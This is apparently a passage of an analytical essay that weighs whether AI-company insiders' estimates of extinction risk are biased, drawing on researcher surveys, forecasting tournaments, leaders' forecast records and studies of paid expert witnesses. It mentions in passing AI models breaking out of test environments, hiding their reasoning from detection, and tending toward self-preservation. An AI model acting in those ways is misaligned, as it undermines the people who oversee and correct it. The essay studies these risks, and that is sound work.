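Nobody in the example lies or changes their mind, but a newspaper reader who follows the resignations hears an estimate of 42%, while an investor who meets the managers hears about 8%. If the company sends five of its least worried employees to a conference, the audience hears 1%. The resignations also lower the average estimate within the company, to 9.5% among the 86 people who stay.

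Samples of outsiders can also be self-selected. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a Harvard event on the subject, the audience's median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment fell in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among AI researchers who had answered a similar question in 2023. The paper attributes the gap partly to changes in the wording and two years of AI progress, and partly to who chooses to attend such an event. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit on existential security, most of them prominent in the AI safety movement or close to it, gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100.

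Anyone who wants to show that outsiders are terrified can find many who are, so a fair comparison needs a list of people compiled by someone who didn't know their opinions.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts comes closest to having such a list for Katja Grace's surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2024 round, published in 2026, had about 1,580 respondents. For the larger 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues tried to contact everyone who had published the year before at six leading AI venues. They reached about 18,500 people, and 2,778 (15%) replied.

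Each respondent got one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% for the version about future AI advances in general, 5% for the version that added a limit of 100 years, and 10% for the version about people being unable to control advanced AI. These medians are inconsistent as probabilities, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome, and one way can't be likelier than all of them together. The wording evidently affected the answers, so the figures are rough.

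Hubinger's percentage was still not unusual, since 47% of researchers gave at least 10% on the general question. His ten-year deadline is much more unusual.

In the same survey, about 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. But 85% of the people invited did not reply, and they may have been less worried. If none of them would have given odds that high, the true share would be about 9%. Grace's team tried to prevent this bias by offering $50 and describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Of the people who started the survey, 95% finished it, so few can have quit when extinction came up.

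As a better check, AI Impacts looked separately at respondents who had given "a little" or "very little" thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, meaning it had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median was 5%, the same as for all respondents. People who have barely thought about a danger are unlikely to fill in a survey because they fear it, so worried volunteers probably don't explain the 5%.

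This check is worse at finding missing skeptics. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). The median answer among people who had thought a lot about AI risk was 9%, and it might have been lower if more people like Dietterich had answered.

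Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that perhaps a tenth of non-respondents stayed away because of their opinions, though she doubts it is that many. Even if a tenth did, and all of them would have answered zero, the median for the whole group would be at about the 45th percentile of the actual answers, which is still 5%. This assumes that the other non-respondents resemble the people who replied. The result would change only if a much larger share had stayed away for that reason.

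The survey's funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, are not neutral either, since both support work on AI risk. Grace replies that much of the money went to respondents in order to reduce bias, which would make little sense if the funders wanted a biased answer. Other teams have found somewhat less worry. Machine learning researchers surveyed in 2019 gave extremely bad outcomes a median probability of 2%, and 72% of 216 computer science professors surveyed in 2023 were optimistic about where AI would end up. But optimists can still see a 5% risk. Among the AI Impacts respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

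### Industry and academia

In the 2023 survey, researchers in industry and researchers in academia both gave a median estimate of 5% for extinction or severe disempowerment. This comparison, reported in the appendices, is the one most relevant to self-interest. Estimates varied more by where respondents had studied than by who employed them, with a median of 10% among those with undergraduate degrees from Asia and 5% among those with degrees from North America and Europe.

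When Grace's team asked about the whole range of outcomes, researchers in industry and academia again gave the same median probability to extremely bad outcomes. Industry researchers gave slightly more probability to extremely good outcomes, about 13% against 10%. If a stake in the industry influenced these answers, it seems to have made people more hopeful.

This is good evidence against the idea that working for a company makes people fear AI. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic and OpenAI, because "industry" includes any company whose researchers publish, so a person who improves warehouse robots counts as much as one who trains Claude. The survey also left out anyone who had not published the year before, which would exclude most executives and any researcher whose company keeps their work secret.

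Industry researchers were also less likely to reply. When Grace's team looked up samples of people who had and hadn't replied, those in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. That would distort the comparison if the industry researchers who replied were unusually worried or calm, and nobody knows whether they were. Academics aren't completely disinterested either, since some take company grants and others hope for company jobs.

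The survey also helps to judge Marks's remark about seniority. Across the field, senior researchers were about as worried as everyone else. Among all respondents, 58% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, compared with 56% of those with more than 10,000 citations and 48% of those with 20 or more years in their field. If concern does rise with rank at Anthropic, seniority in AI research doesn't explain it by itself. The senior staff may have seen more alarming evidence, or the people who joined Anthropic early, and so became senior, may have been the most worried to begin with.

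### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The best evidence that disinterested people worry less comes from superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. They are generalists, and most have no professional stake in whether AI is dangerous.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes the event, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists considered threats to humanity between June and October 2022. Grace and colleagues give the medians for one question, the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

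| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| Experts on nuclear and biological risks | 2% | 1.00–4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10% |
| Experts on existential risk in general | 4.75% | 1.9–14% |

The AI experts' median is 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. This gap alone doesn't show that a stake in AI creates fear of AI. The experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics had no obvious stake in AI, and their median of 2% is much closer to the AI experts' than to the superforecasters'. All three expert groups study catastrophes or technologies that could cause them, and most people who think catastrophe is a negligible worry would choose another subject.

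Critics of the tournament also object to the experts' social circle. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and it has long treated AI as a major threat. Its meetups had been attended by 42% of the experts but only 9% of the superforecasters. Friends in the movement may have made the experts more worried, or worried people may have joined it. Either way, these experts are a poor sample of AI researchers in general. The superforecasters may be a selected group too, because a good forecaster who came to fear AI might have gone to work on the problem and stopped being a generalist.

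Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists and superforecasters talked for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither group materially changed the other's mind. So the specialists probably did not have some striking public fact that the superforecasters had overlooked. This inference doesn't extend to private information from inside AI companies, because the tournament gave nobody access to unreleased models.

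The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all specialists, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the skeptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The first estimate is more than 160 times the second, but the organizers recruited people because they disagreed, so the gap is weak evidence of how far apart typical specialists and forecasters are.

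The format of a question can change the answer even more than that. When the tournament's organizers asked college graduates about extinction from AI, the typical answer was 5%. When they first showed people the odds of some very unlikely events, it was about 1 in 15 million. The tournament's participants had seen a list of earlier predictions that were mostly around 5%. The individual figures are therefore not very reliable. The gaps between groups are more informative, because everyone in a given study answered questions in much the same format.

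Having no stake in AI does not make a forecaster right. Superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than experts did on questions that have since resolved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

### The panel of 2025

The same institute has also compared professions directly. Since June 2025, its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has collected monthly forecasts from more than 300 experts, including 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists.

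After three rounds, the institute compared every pair of professions on each question where one answer clearly implied more AI progress than another. Of 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference. About 20 (5%) would be expected to do so by chance even if the professions thought exactly alike. The institute considers 32 close to what chance would produce. The same people answered all the questions, so one unusual group of economists could account for several of the differences beyond the expected 20.

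The panel gave little support to the popular beliefs that economists doubt AI and that company employees oversell it. But a moderate difference between small groups may not reach statistical significance, and only 20 of the 76 industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The questions were also about progress, such as how many working hours AI would assist by 2030, and people who agree about how capable AI will become can still disagree about whether it will kill anyone.

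The leaders of AI companies did differ from the panel. In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, while the panel's median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030. Chief executives' views may therefore not be typical of the industry. These executives could know more than the panel, have more to sell, or have become chief executives partly because they like making bold predictions.

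### Safety researchers and everyone else

Unlike an average academic, Hubinger and Marks work for an AI company and work on safety. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and compared them on both points. Respondents rated their agreement with the statement that catastrophic risks from AI "are generally overstated", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

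People in industry were slightly less worried than academics, averaging 3.57 compared with 3.27, but only about 18 respondents worked in industry, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Safety researchers were much more worried, averaging 1.57. There were only about ten of them, and most came from a Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

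The right comparison for Hubinger is therefore a safety researcher who doesn't work for an AI company, but nobody has made that comparison properly. The summit attendees' median of 25% suggests that people in the safety movement can be at least as worried as he is without owning Anthropic shares. However, some attendees may work at AI companies, and the question they answered covered the whole century.

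Safety researchers have a professional stake in the danger, but they also know more about the arguments for it. Field asked people how well they knew terms such as "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors). Among those who knew that term well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

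Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research rather than from disagreement with it. The pattern fits this explanation, but it would also appear if people who already feared AI were more likely to read about safety research. The connection was also weak. Familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation, explained only about 5% of the variation in whether people thought the risks overstated.

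Field also ran a small experiment that bears on his explanation. He randomly assigned participants to read one of four short passages, three warning about technology and one an ordinary news article, then asked about their beliefs again. Hardly anyone's opinion changed. If skepticism came mainly from ignorance of the arguments, a good summary of them should have had some effect, though a five-minute reading is a weak test.

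The 111 respondents were 10% of the people Field emailed, and he acknowledges that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

### A survey of company staff

In these studies, thousands of researchers with no connection to Anthropic or OpenAI gave a probability of AI killing everyone that would be alarming in any other industry. This rules out the simplest version of the charge, that only people who profit from AI think it might do so. The studies don't show whether staff at the leading companies are more worried than similar people elsewhere or, if they are, whether the cause is the evidence they see, the shares they own, the influence of colleagues or the kind of person who applies. No published survey has used a random sample of those staff.

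Such a survey would be easy to design. An outside body would need full staff lists from the companies so that it could choose whom to ask, and it would have to guarantee that no employer could see anyone's answers. It would use the AI Impacts wording so that readers could compare the results with those for other researchers. If the true share of people who give at least a 10% risk were 47% among outside researchers and 60% among company staff, a sample of about 230 from each group would be enough to detect the difference four times out of five. More than five times that many employees signed July's statement on pacing AI.

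The choice of comparison groups would matter more than the sample size. One group could be people who turned down a job offer from Anthropic, since they resemble its staff in skill but own none of its shares. Former employees should also be included, even those who left without commenting publicly.

Asking employees for their estimates when they join and again a year later would help to separate selection from influence. If new employees already put the risk at 15% in their first week, the company is attracting worried people. If their estimates instead rise from 5% to 15% over the year, something at the company changed their minds. To find out what, the survey could compare employees who test unreleased models with those who work in accounts or sales. Both groups own shares and work alongside the same worried colleagues, but only the testers see what the models do. If only the testers' estimates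 rise, the most likely explanation is what they saw in the models.

AI companies could obstruct a survey of their employees by refusing to hand over staff lists. But Anthropic has already agreed to host outside evaluators, who could ask several hundred of its staff the same few questions.

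## How accurate insiders' forecasts have been

Nobody can score Hubinger's extinction estimate yet. Even if humanity survives to 2036, that won't prove him wrong, since "above 10%" allows an almost 90% chance of survival. But insiders have also forecast what AI would be able to do and by when, and some of those dates have passed.

Insiders' forecasts of AI progress are the closest available test of the judgment of those who warn about extinction. Most accounts of an AI catastrophe begin with AI far more capable than people, so someone who repeatedly predicts such AI too early is a poor guide to the danger. The forecasts also offer a test of self-interest, because if company leaders made their predictions to impress investors, they should have predicted much faster progress than occurred.

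### Leaders and the expert panel

The leaders' forecasts can be compared with those of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that they wrote down in advance how they would judge most of the questions, which company leaders seldom do.

The table pairs leaders' forecasts with the panel's forecast on the closest question, which is often only a loose match. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind. In the "rapid progress" scenario, the fastest of three that the panel considered for 2030, AI can surpass the best human minds and workers.

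| Leader's forecast | Panel's forecast in 2025 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, December 2024: AI smarter than any single human by the end of 2025 | On average, 23% of panelists will say in December 2030 that progress was rapid | Leader missed; panel open |
| Amodei, January 2025: AI better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027 | As above | Both open |
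| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code within three to six months | AI assists with 18% of US work hours by 2030 | Leader missed; panel open |
| Amodei, May 2025: AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years | White-collar jobs grow 2% by 2030 | Both open |
| Hassabis, January 2025: a Millennium Prize problem solved within a year or a year and a half | 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | Leader missed narrowly; panel open |
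| None | AI scores 75% on the FrontierMath benchmark by 2030; 23% of experts expect at least 90% | AI reached 94% by September 2026 |

Musk's forecast is the clearest failure, though he hedged it by calling the outcome "increasingly likely". He had also been wrong before. According to Intelligibberish's *The Prediction Reckoning* (2026), when asked in May 2024 how long it would take to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental work people can, he answered "Next year".

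AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five forecasts settled by 4 September, four of them misses: Musk's 2025 deadline, Amodei's forecast about code, Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. The fifth, that AI would win a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, came true. This success rate may not be representative, because the site logs "the loudest public predictions", which are probably bolder than most. It also grades a forecast that comes true three months late the same as one that never comes true.

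Some of the grades are debatable too. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, agree that agents sold as personal assistants struggled to find users in 2025. But they note that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was bringing in over $500 million a year by that September. Whether agents had joined the workforce depends on how many would have to be in use for that to count.

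At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei forecast that AI would be writing 90% of "the code" within three to six months, and essentially all of it within twelve. A year later, according to thinkaiprompt, AI was helping with about 46% of files among users who had switched on the AI feature on GitHub, a site where programmers store their work. When people challenged him, Amodei said the forecast had come true at Anthropic. Perhaps it had, but the forecast still counts as a miss because his original words didn't limit it to one company that builds coding tools.

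Anthropic also made a written forecast, telling the White House in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* calls Anthropic the only AI company known to have an official forecast of this kind, and expresses skepticism that it will come true. The forecast period has begun but hasn't ended. AI has done Nobel-level work in mathematics, but Anthropic would need to show the same in most other fields, and there is no agreement on who would judge that.

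The unemployment forecast can't be proven wrong before May 2030, because Amodei allowed up to five years. AI has had no large effect on overall employment so far.

### The results in mathematics

FrontierMath is a set of problems of the kind that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. The best score was 19% when the panel's organizers wrote their question. The median expert expected 75% by 2030, and 23% of the experts expected at least 90%, which the organizers call saturation. (The 23% is a share of experts. It isn't the panel's estimate of the chance of saturation, as people sometimes assume.)

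Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI scored about 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Before the question closes in 2030, the organizers could adjust the score if models had trained on the problems, or have models retested if someone had changed the problems. Otherwise, the median expert's forecast was too low, and AI passed it more than four years before the question closes.

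The panel's question left out Tier 4, a harder set of problems that can take experts weeks or months. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, and the benchmark's developer, Epoch AI, declared the tier saturated, as Sina reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to each of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Mathematicians had solved one before 2026. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to a second, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

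Williams (2026) explains in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the Riemann proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, independent mathematicians ran it through several checkers and found every step valid. As recently as August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* had said that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved than it had been a week earlier.

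Even so, the panel's forecast about these problems is still open, because the question depends on a report from the Clay Institute. The institute considers a problem solved only after a qualifying outlet has published the solution, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians around the world generally accept it. Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who also works on the panel, went through these rules in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He put the chance of success by 2027 at 2%, mainly because of the two-year wait. If he has read the rules correctly, the 2027 question will resolve as "no" even though AI had helped to solve two of the problems by November 2026.

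A majority of five specialists must also agree that the AI's part was original, important and probably impossible to produce without the AI. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search himself and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, so the specialists may disagree about whether Claude's part qualifies.

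These rules make the panel look more pessimistic about AI's abilities than it was. *Wave 2* (2025), a report by LEAP, quotes some members who gave low forecasts because they thought the mathematics was too hard for AI, and others who did so because of the details of the rules.

Other forecasts without the two-year wait also predicted dates that were too late. Todd cites the 2024 AI Impacts survey, in which researchers' median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054. On the prediction site Metaculus, seventeen forecasters gave a median of December 2035 for *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem*. However, they were forecasting an AI that worked independently and published in a peer-reviewed journal, so Alpöge's proof might not count.

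### Whether to believe Hassabis

Panel members forecasting the Millennium Prize question disagreed about how much weight to give an insider's claim. In January 2025 Hassabis said that DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems. Members who gave high forecasts often cited this as strong evidence, while those who gave low ones mostly ignored it or dismissed it as a company pronouncement. One of the low forecasters quoted the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems.

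Mayland gave the remark more weight in his forecast than any other single factor. He considered whether Hassabis was a serious person or was exaggerating, and settled on 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median.

Hassabis predicted a solution within 18 months. OpenAI produced one after about 20, so he was also wrong about which company would do it. The Clay Institute's president, who knew the problems well and had no AI product to sell, was much further off. A listener who discounted Hassabis's forecast because of his job would have made her own less accurate.

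This is one remark, and it stands out partly because it nearly came true. Hassabis also had private information about a project at his own company and some control over how many people worked on it. He would have neither advantage in predicting what governments will do about AI in 2035.

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was another of the few to predict AI's mathematical progress. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

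### How far off the leaders were

Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. By his rule of thumb, when leaders said something would happen in six months, it took six to 18 months.

Todd isn't a neutral judge. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing the companies' hype. But by his own assessment, most of his wrong forecasts predicted slower progress than occurred, and anyone can compare the forecasts with the benchmark scores.

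His verdict is compatible with the Ledger's poor marks. If developments that a leader predicts within six months usually take a year, he will miss nearly every deadline, yet he may be closer than an expert who expected them in five years. An investor deciding whether to buy shares this month may care most about the missed deadline, but someone wondering whether society has 20 years to prepare should care more about the size of the error.

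If longer forecasts also take up to three times as long as predicted to come true, AI that is better than almost all humans, which Amodei forecast by the end of 2027, could arrive as late as 2033. This is a guess, because nobody has yet been able to test whether the pattern holds for forecasts that long.

Daniel Kokotajlo's record is easier to measure. In April 2025, about a year after he left OpenAI, he and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario full of dated predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions in February 2026 and found that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. At 65%, developments predicted to take a year took about 18 months.

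Some of the scenario's predictions were too high and others too low. It predicted that AI would score 85% on a test of fixing software bugs by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. It also predicted that OpenAI's annual revenue would be $18 billion by the end of that year, and the company reached about $20 billion. Kokotajlo was grading his own work, though he and Lifland published a spreadsheet of every prediction so that others could check the grading.

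Some forecasters without a company's private information did well too. In a survey covered by Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The same respondents were 20 percentage points too low on a test of hacking skill. So people could predict 2025 fairly well from public trends, at least a year ahead.

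Todd suggests why many people didn't. When AI's score on a hard test rises from 2% to 4%, people see a gain of two points and expect a few more next year. But if progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, doubling from 2% to 4% is as big a step as doubling from 10% to 20%.

### The 2022 tournament

The 2022 forecasting tournament allows a fairer comparison because superforecasters and experts answered under the same rules. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. On those, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

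The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the experts forecast AI progress more accurately than the other group, though both groups underestimated it. The percentages below are the probabilities each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
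| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These are four results, but they aren't four independent surprises. Language models improved faster than people expected, which raised all the scores together.

The experts may also have been lucky on AI. People who specialize in a technology may generally expect it to advance quickly, and AI did. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The experts expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

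Neither group beat two very simple methods, assuming nothing would change and extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow-changing quantities, which suit such methods.

The institute also checked whether participants who were more accurate on short-term questions gave different estimates of existential risk, and found correlations that were all close to zero. So although the superforecasters failed to foresee AI's progress and the experts did better, that doesn't by itself show whether the superforecasters' low estimate of extinction risk or the experts' higher one is more accurate. But the test could have missed a modest link, because it used only 38 questions, many of them unrelated to AI, and the participants were similarly skilled. More questions close in 2030.

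### The panel's revisions in spring 2026

The expert panel's forecasts have lagged behind AI progress. In late 2025 its median member expected AI to score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledged that GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. The set contained only 15 problems, so a score of 33% meant solving five.

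Between 20 April and 11 May 2026 the institute asked members again how much AI would matter by 2040, using a scale on which 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who took part both times:

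| Group | Average in summer 2025 | Average in spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

Superforecasters had been further behind than experts and, as one would hope, revised their forecasts about twice as much. Most individuals changed their forecasts little, and 11% lowered theirs by more than one point.

The panel also forecast METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, eight months later. On 8 May, within three weeks of the survey's opening and before it closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos.

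The panel still expected AGI later than the leaders did. Experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, their median date was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047. Under the panel's definition, AGI has to outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Anthropic's forecast for early 2027 is worded differently, but it and the panel's forecast are unlikely to both be right. The panel made these forecasts before the autumn's mathematical results, so its members may have changed their views again since.

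### From capabilities to catastrophe

In a comment on *The case for AGI by 2030*, a reader argued that chief executives' forecasts are weak evidence because their incentives outweigh any amount of intelligence. He preferred outside forecasters, and cited a survey in which superforecasters gave a median date of 2081 for AGI. That was reasonable advice in 2025, but someone who followed it would have forecast AI's progress in mathematics poorly. Predictions of fast progress helped the companies raise money, which is a reason to check them, but several were more accurate than the median forecasts of people with less to gain.

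A leader could also have forecast well without knowing much, because someone who says "soon" about everything will look insightful whenever progress is fast. One way to tell knowledge from habit is to compare accuracy across different kinds of question. The leaders were most accurate about what models would be able to do, but they overestimated how quickly other people would use them, as in their forecasts about radiologists and code.

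That difference matters when estimating the risk of extinction, which depends on what people do as well as on what machines can do. The outsider in the earlier calculation might raise her estimate of the chance of superintelligence because of the leaders' record. But she can't learn from their record on benchmarks how likely people are to lose control of it, or whether everyone would then die.

Kokotajlo predicted the pace of AI better than most, and he thinks there is about an 80% chance that AI kills everyone. Amodei also expected fast progress but put the chance at 25%. Since people who agree about the pace can disagree this widely about the danger, a good record of predicting the pace isn't enough to decide which of them to believe.

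Insiders' judgment would be easier to test if they forecast the steps between capability and catastrophe, such as how often models will break out of test environments next year, or whether a company will find a reliable way to detect a model that hides its reasoning. If each forecast had a fixed deadline and a named judge, listeners could score insiders on the danger itself without waiting for a catastrophe.

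## How a financial stake changes expert judgement in other fields

Surveys and forecasting records can't show how much a job at an AI company changes a person's beliefs, because people choose where to work. To measure that properly, someone would have to randomly assign half of a group of researchers to work at Anthropic and compare their risk estimates with the other half's a year later. Psychologists have run a similar experiment with expert witnesses. Medical researchers have compared thousands of drug trials by who paid for them, and the space shuttle flew enough missions to show whether its managers or its engineers had judged its risks more accurately.

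### How American courts admit paid experts

Each side in an American trial usually finds and pays its own experts. Ordinary witnesses mostly have to stick to what they saw and heard, but Federal Rule of Evidence 702 lets a witness give opinions if he qualifies as an expert through knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. In the text that appears in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces' *Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses*, the side that calls him must also show that his testimony more likely than not meets four conditions:

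- His specialized knowledge will help the judge or jury understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact.
- He has sufficient facts or data.
- He used reliable principles and methods.
- His opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

The judge must make findings on these conditions only if the other side objects, according to the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025). The rule took its modern form from three Supreme Court decisions in the 1990s, beginning with *Daubert* in 1993. The Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian lawyers' group, describes the latest amendment, made in December 2023, as an attempt to correct more than two decades of missteps by federal courts. Many judges had been letting juries decide whether an expert had enough data, although the rule assigns that decision to the judge.

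None of the four conditions concerns who pays the expert. Judges normally treat a witness's bias as a matter of weight, which means the jury hears the witness and decides how far to believe him. The opposing lawyer can ask him in front of the jury how much he is earning and how often he testifies for the same side. If payment disqualified experts, courts would hear from very few of them and would lose what the rest know.

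The Supreme Court took a similar view of unreliable forecasts in the case of Thomas Barefoot, whom Texas executed in 1984. A jury had sentenced him to death after two psychiatrists testified that he would remain dangerous. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* recounts his argument that they had no grounds for predicting this. The Court let the testimony stand, reasoning that a jury could weigh it with the help of cross-examination and opposing experts.

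Lawyers in most states may pay an expert witness an hourly rate, but not a fee that depends on winning the case. An AI researcher who owns shares in his company is closer to the forbidden arrangement than to the hourly one if his testimony can affect the share price.

Leaving judges to weigh an expert's bias works only if they are willing to discount what the expert says. *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness* (Short, 2024) describes a survey in which 75 Canadian judges read partial transcripts that included an expert's assessment of an offender's risk. 77% of the judges accepted everything the expert said, and only one disregarded it completely. The experts may have deserved that trust, but the judges evidently weren't in the habit of discounting expert testimony.

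Hubinger would easily qualify as an expert under Rule 702, and he could probably testify about what a model did in a test he had run. A court would be more likely to exclude his "above 10%" estimate because his post gives neither data nor a method, an objection that would apply whether or not he owned shares.

### The same files, scored for two sides

Lawyers look for experts who will support them, so prosecution and defense experts could disagree even if payment never changed anyone's mind. In a study published in 2013, Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues used an elaborate deception to separate the effect of payment from the effect of lawyers choosing favorable experts. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* describes the deception.

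Researchers offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists two days of free training in assessing sex offenders, in return for paid consulting afterwards. Pacific Standard reports that 118 people from 15 states signed up, and 108 came back about three weeks later to score files for up to $400. Each spent 15 minutes with a lawyer, who told a randomly chosen half that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defense.

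As a prosecutor, the lawyer said that the offenders his office brought to trial were more likely than others to reoffend, but as a defense attorney he said that not every sex offender posed a high risk. He also hinted at future work. The experts then scored the same files from real cases. The researchers discarded the scores of four experts who guessed that something was wrong. Short reports that the study had 99 experts.

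The experts used two standard tools. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) gives a score of up to 40 and requires a good deal of judgement, for example about whether someone is "glib". The Static-99R gives a score of up to 12, mostly by counting recorded facts such as age and earlier convictions.

Prosecution experts scored the three main offenders about three points higher on the PCL-R than defense experts did. Short gives effect sizes, which are the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. The last column below converts them into the chance that a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defense expert, assuming bell-shaped distributions. The last row comes from an earlier study in which Murrie's team examined 23 real trials in Texas.

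| Scores | Effect size | Chance that the prosecution expert scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| If payment made no difference | 0 | 50% |
| Static-99R, experiment | 0.14–0.42 | 54–62% |
| PCL-R, experiment | 0.55–0.85 | 65–73% |
| PCL-R, real trials | 1.03 | 77% |

Scores differed more between psychologists who believed they were working for opposite sides when the tool left more to judgement. *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has* (2013) reports that on the Static-99R, which left less to judgement, the difference was statistically significant in only one of the four cases.

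Even moderate effects can matter in court, where a jury usually hears one expert from each side. When the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defense expert, the prosecution's PCL-R score was more than six points higher in 29% of pairs. Ordinary scoring error should produce a gap that large in fewer than 3%. Evaluators often treat a score of 30 as the threshold for dangerousness, so a six-point difference can change how an expert describes a defendant.

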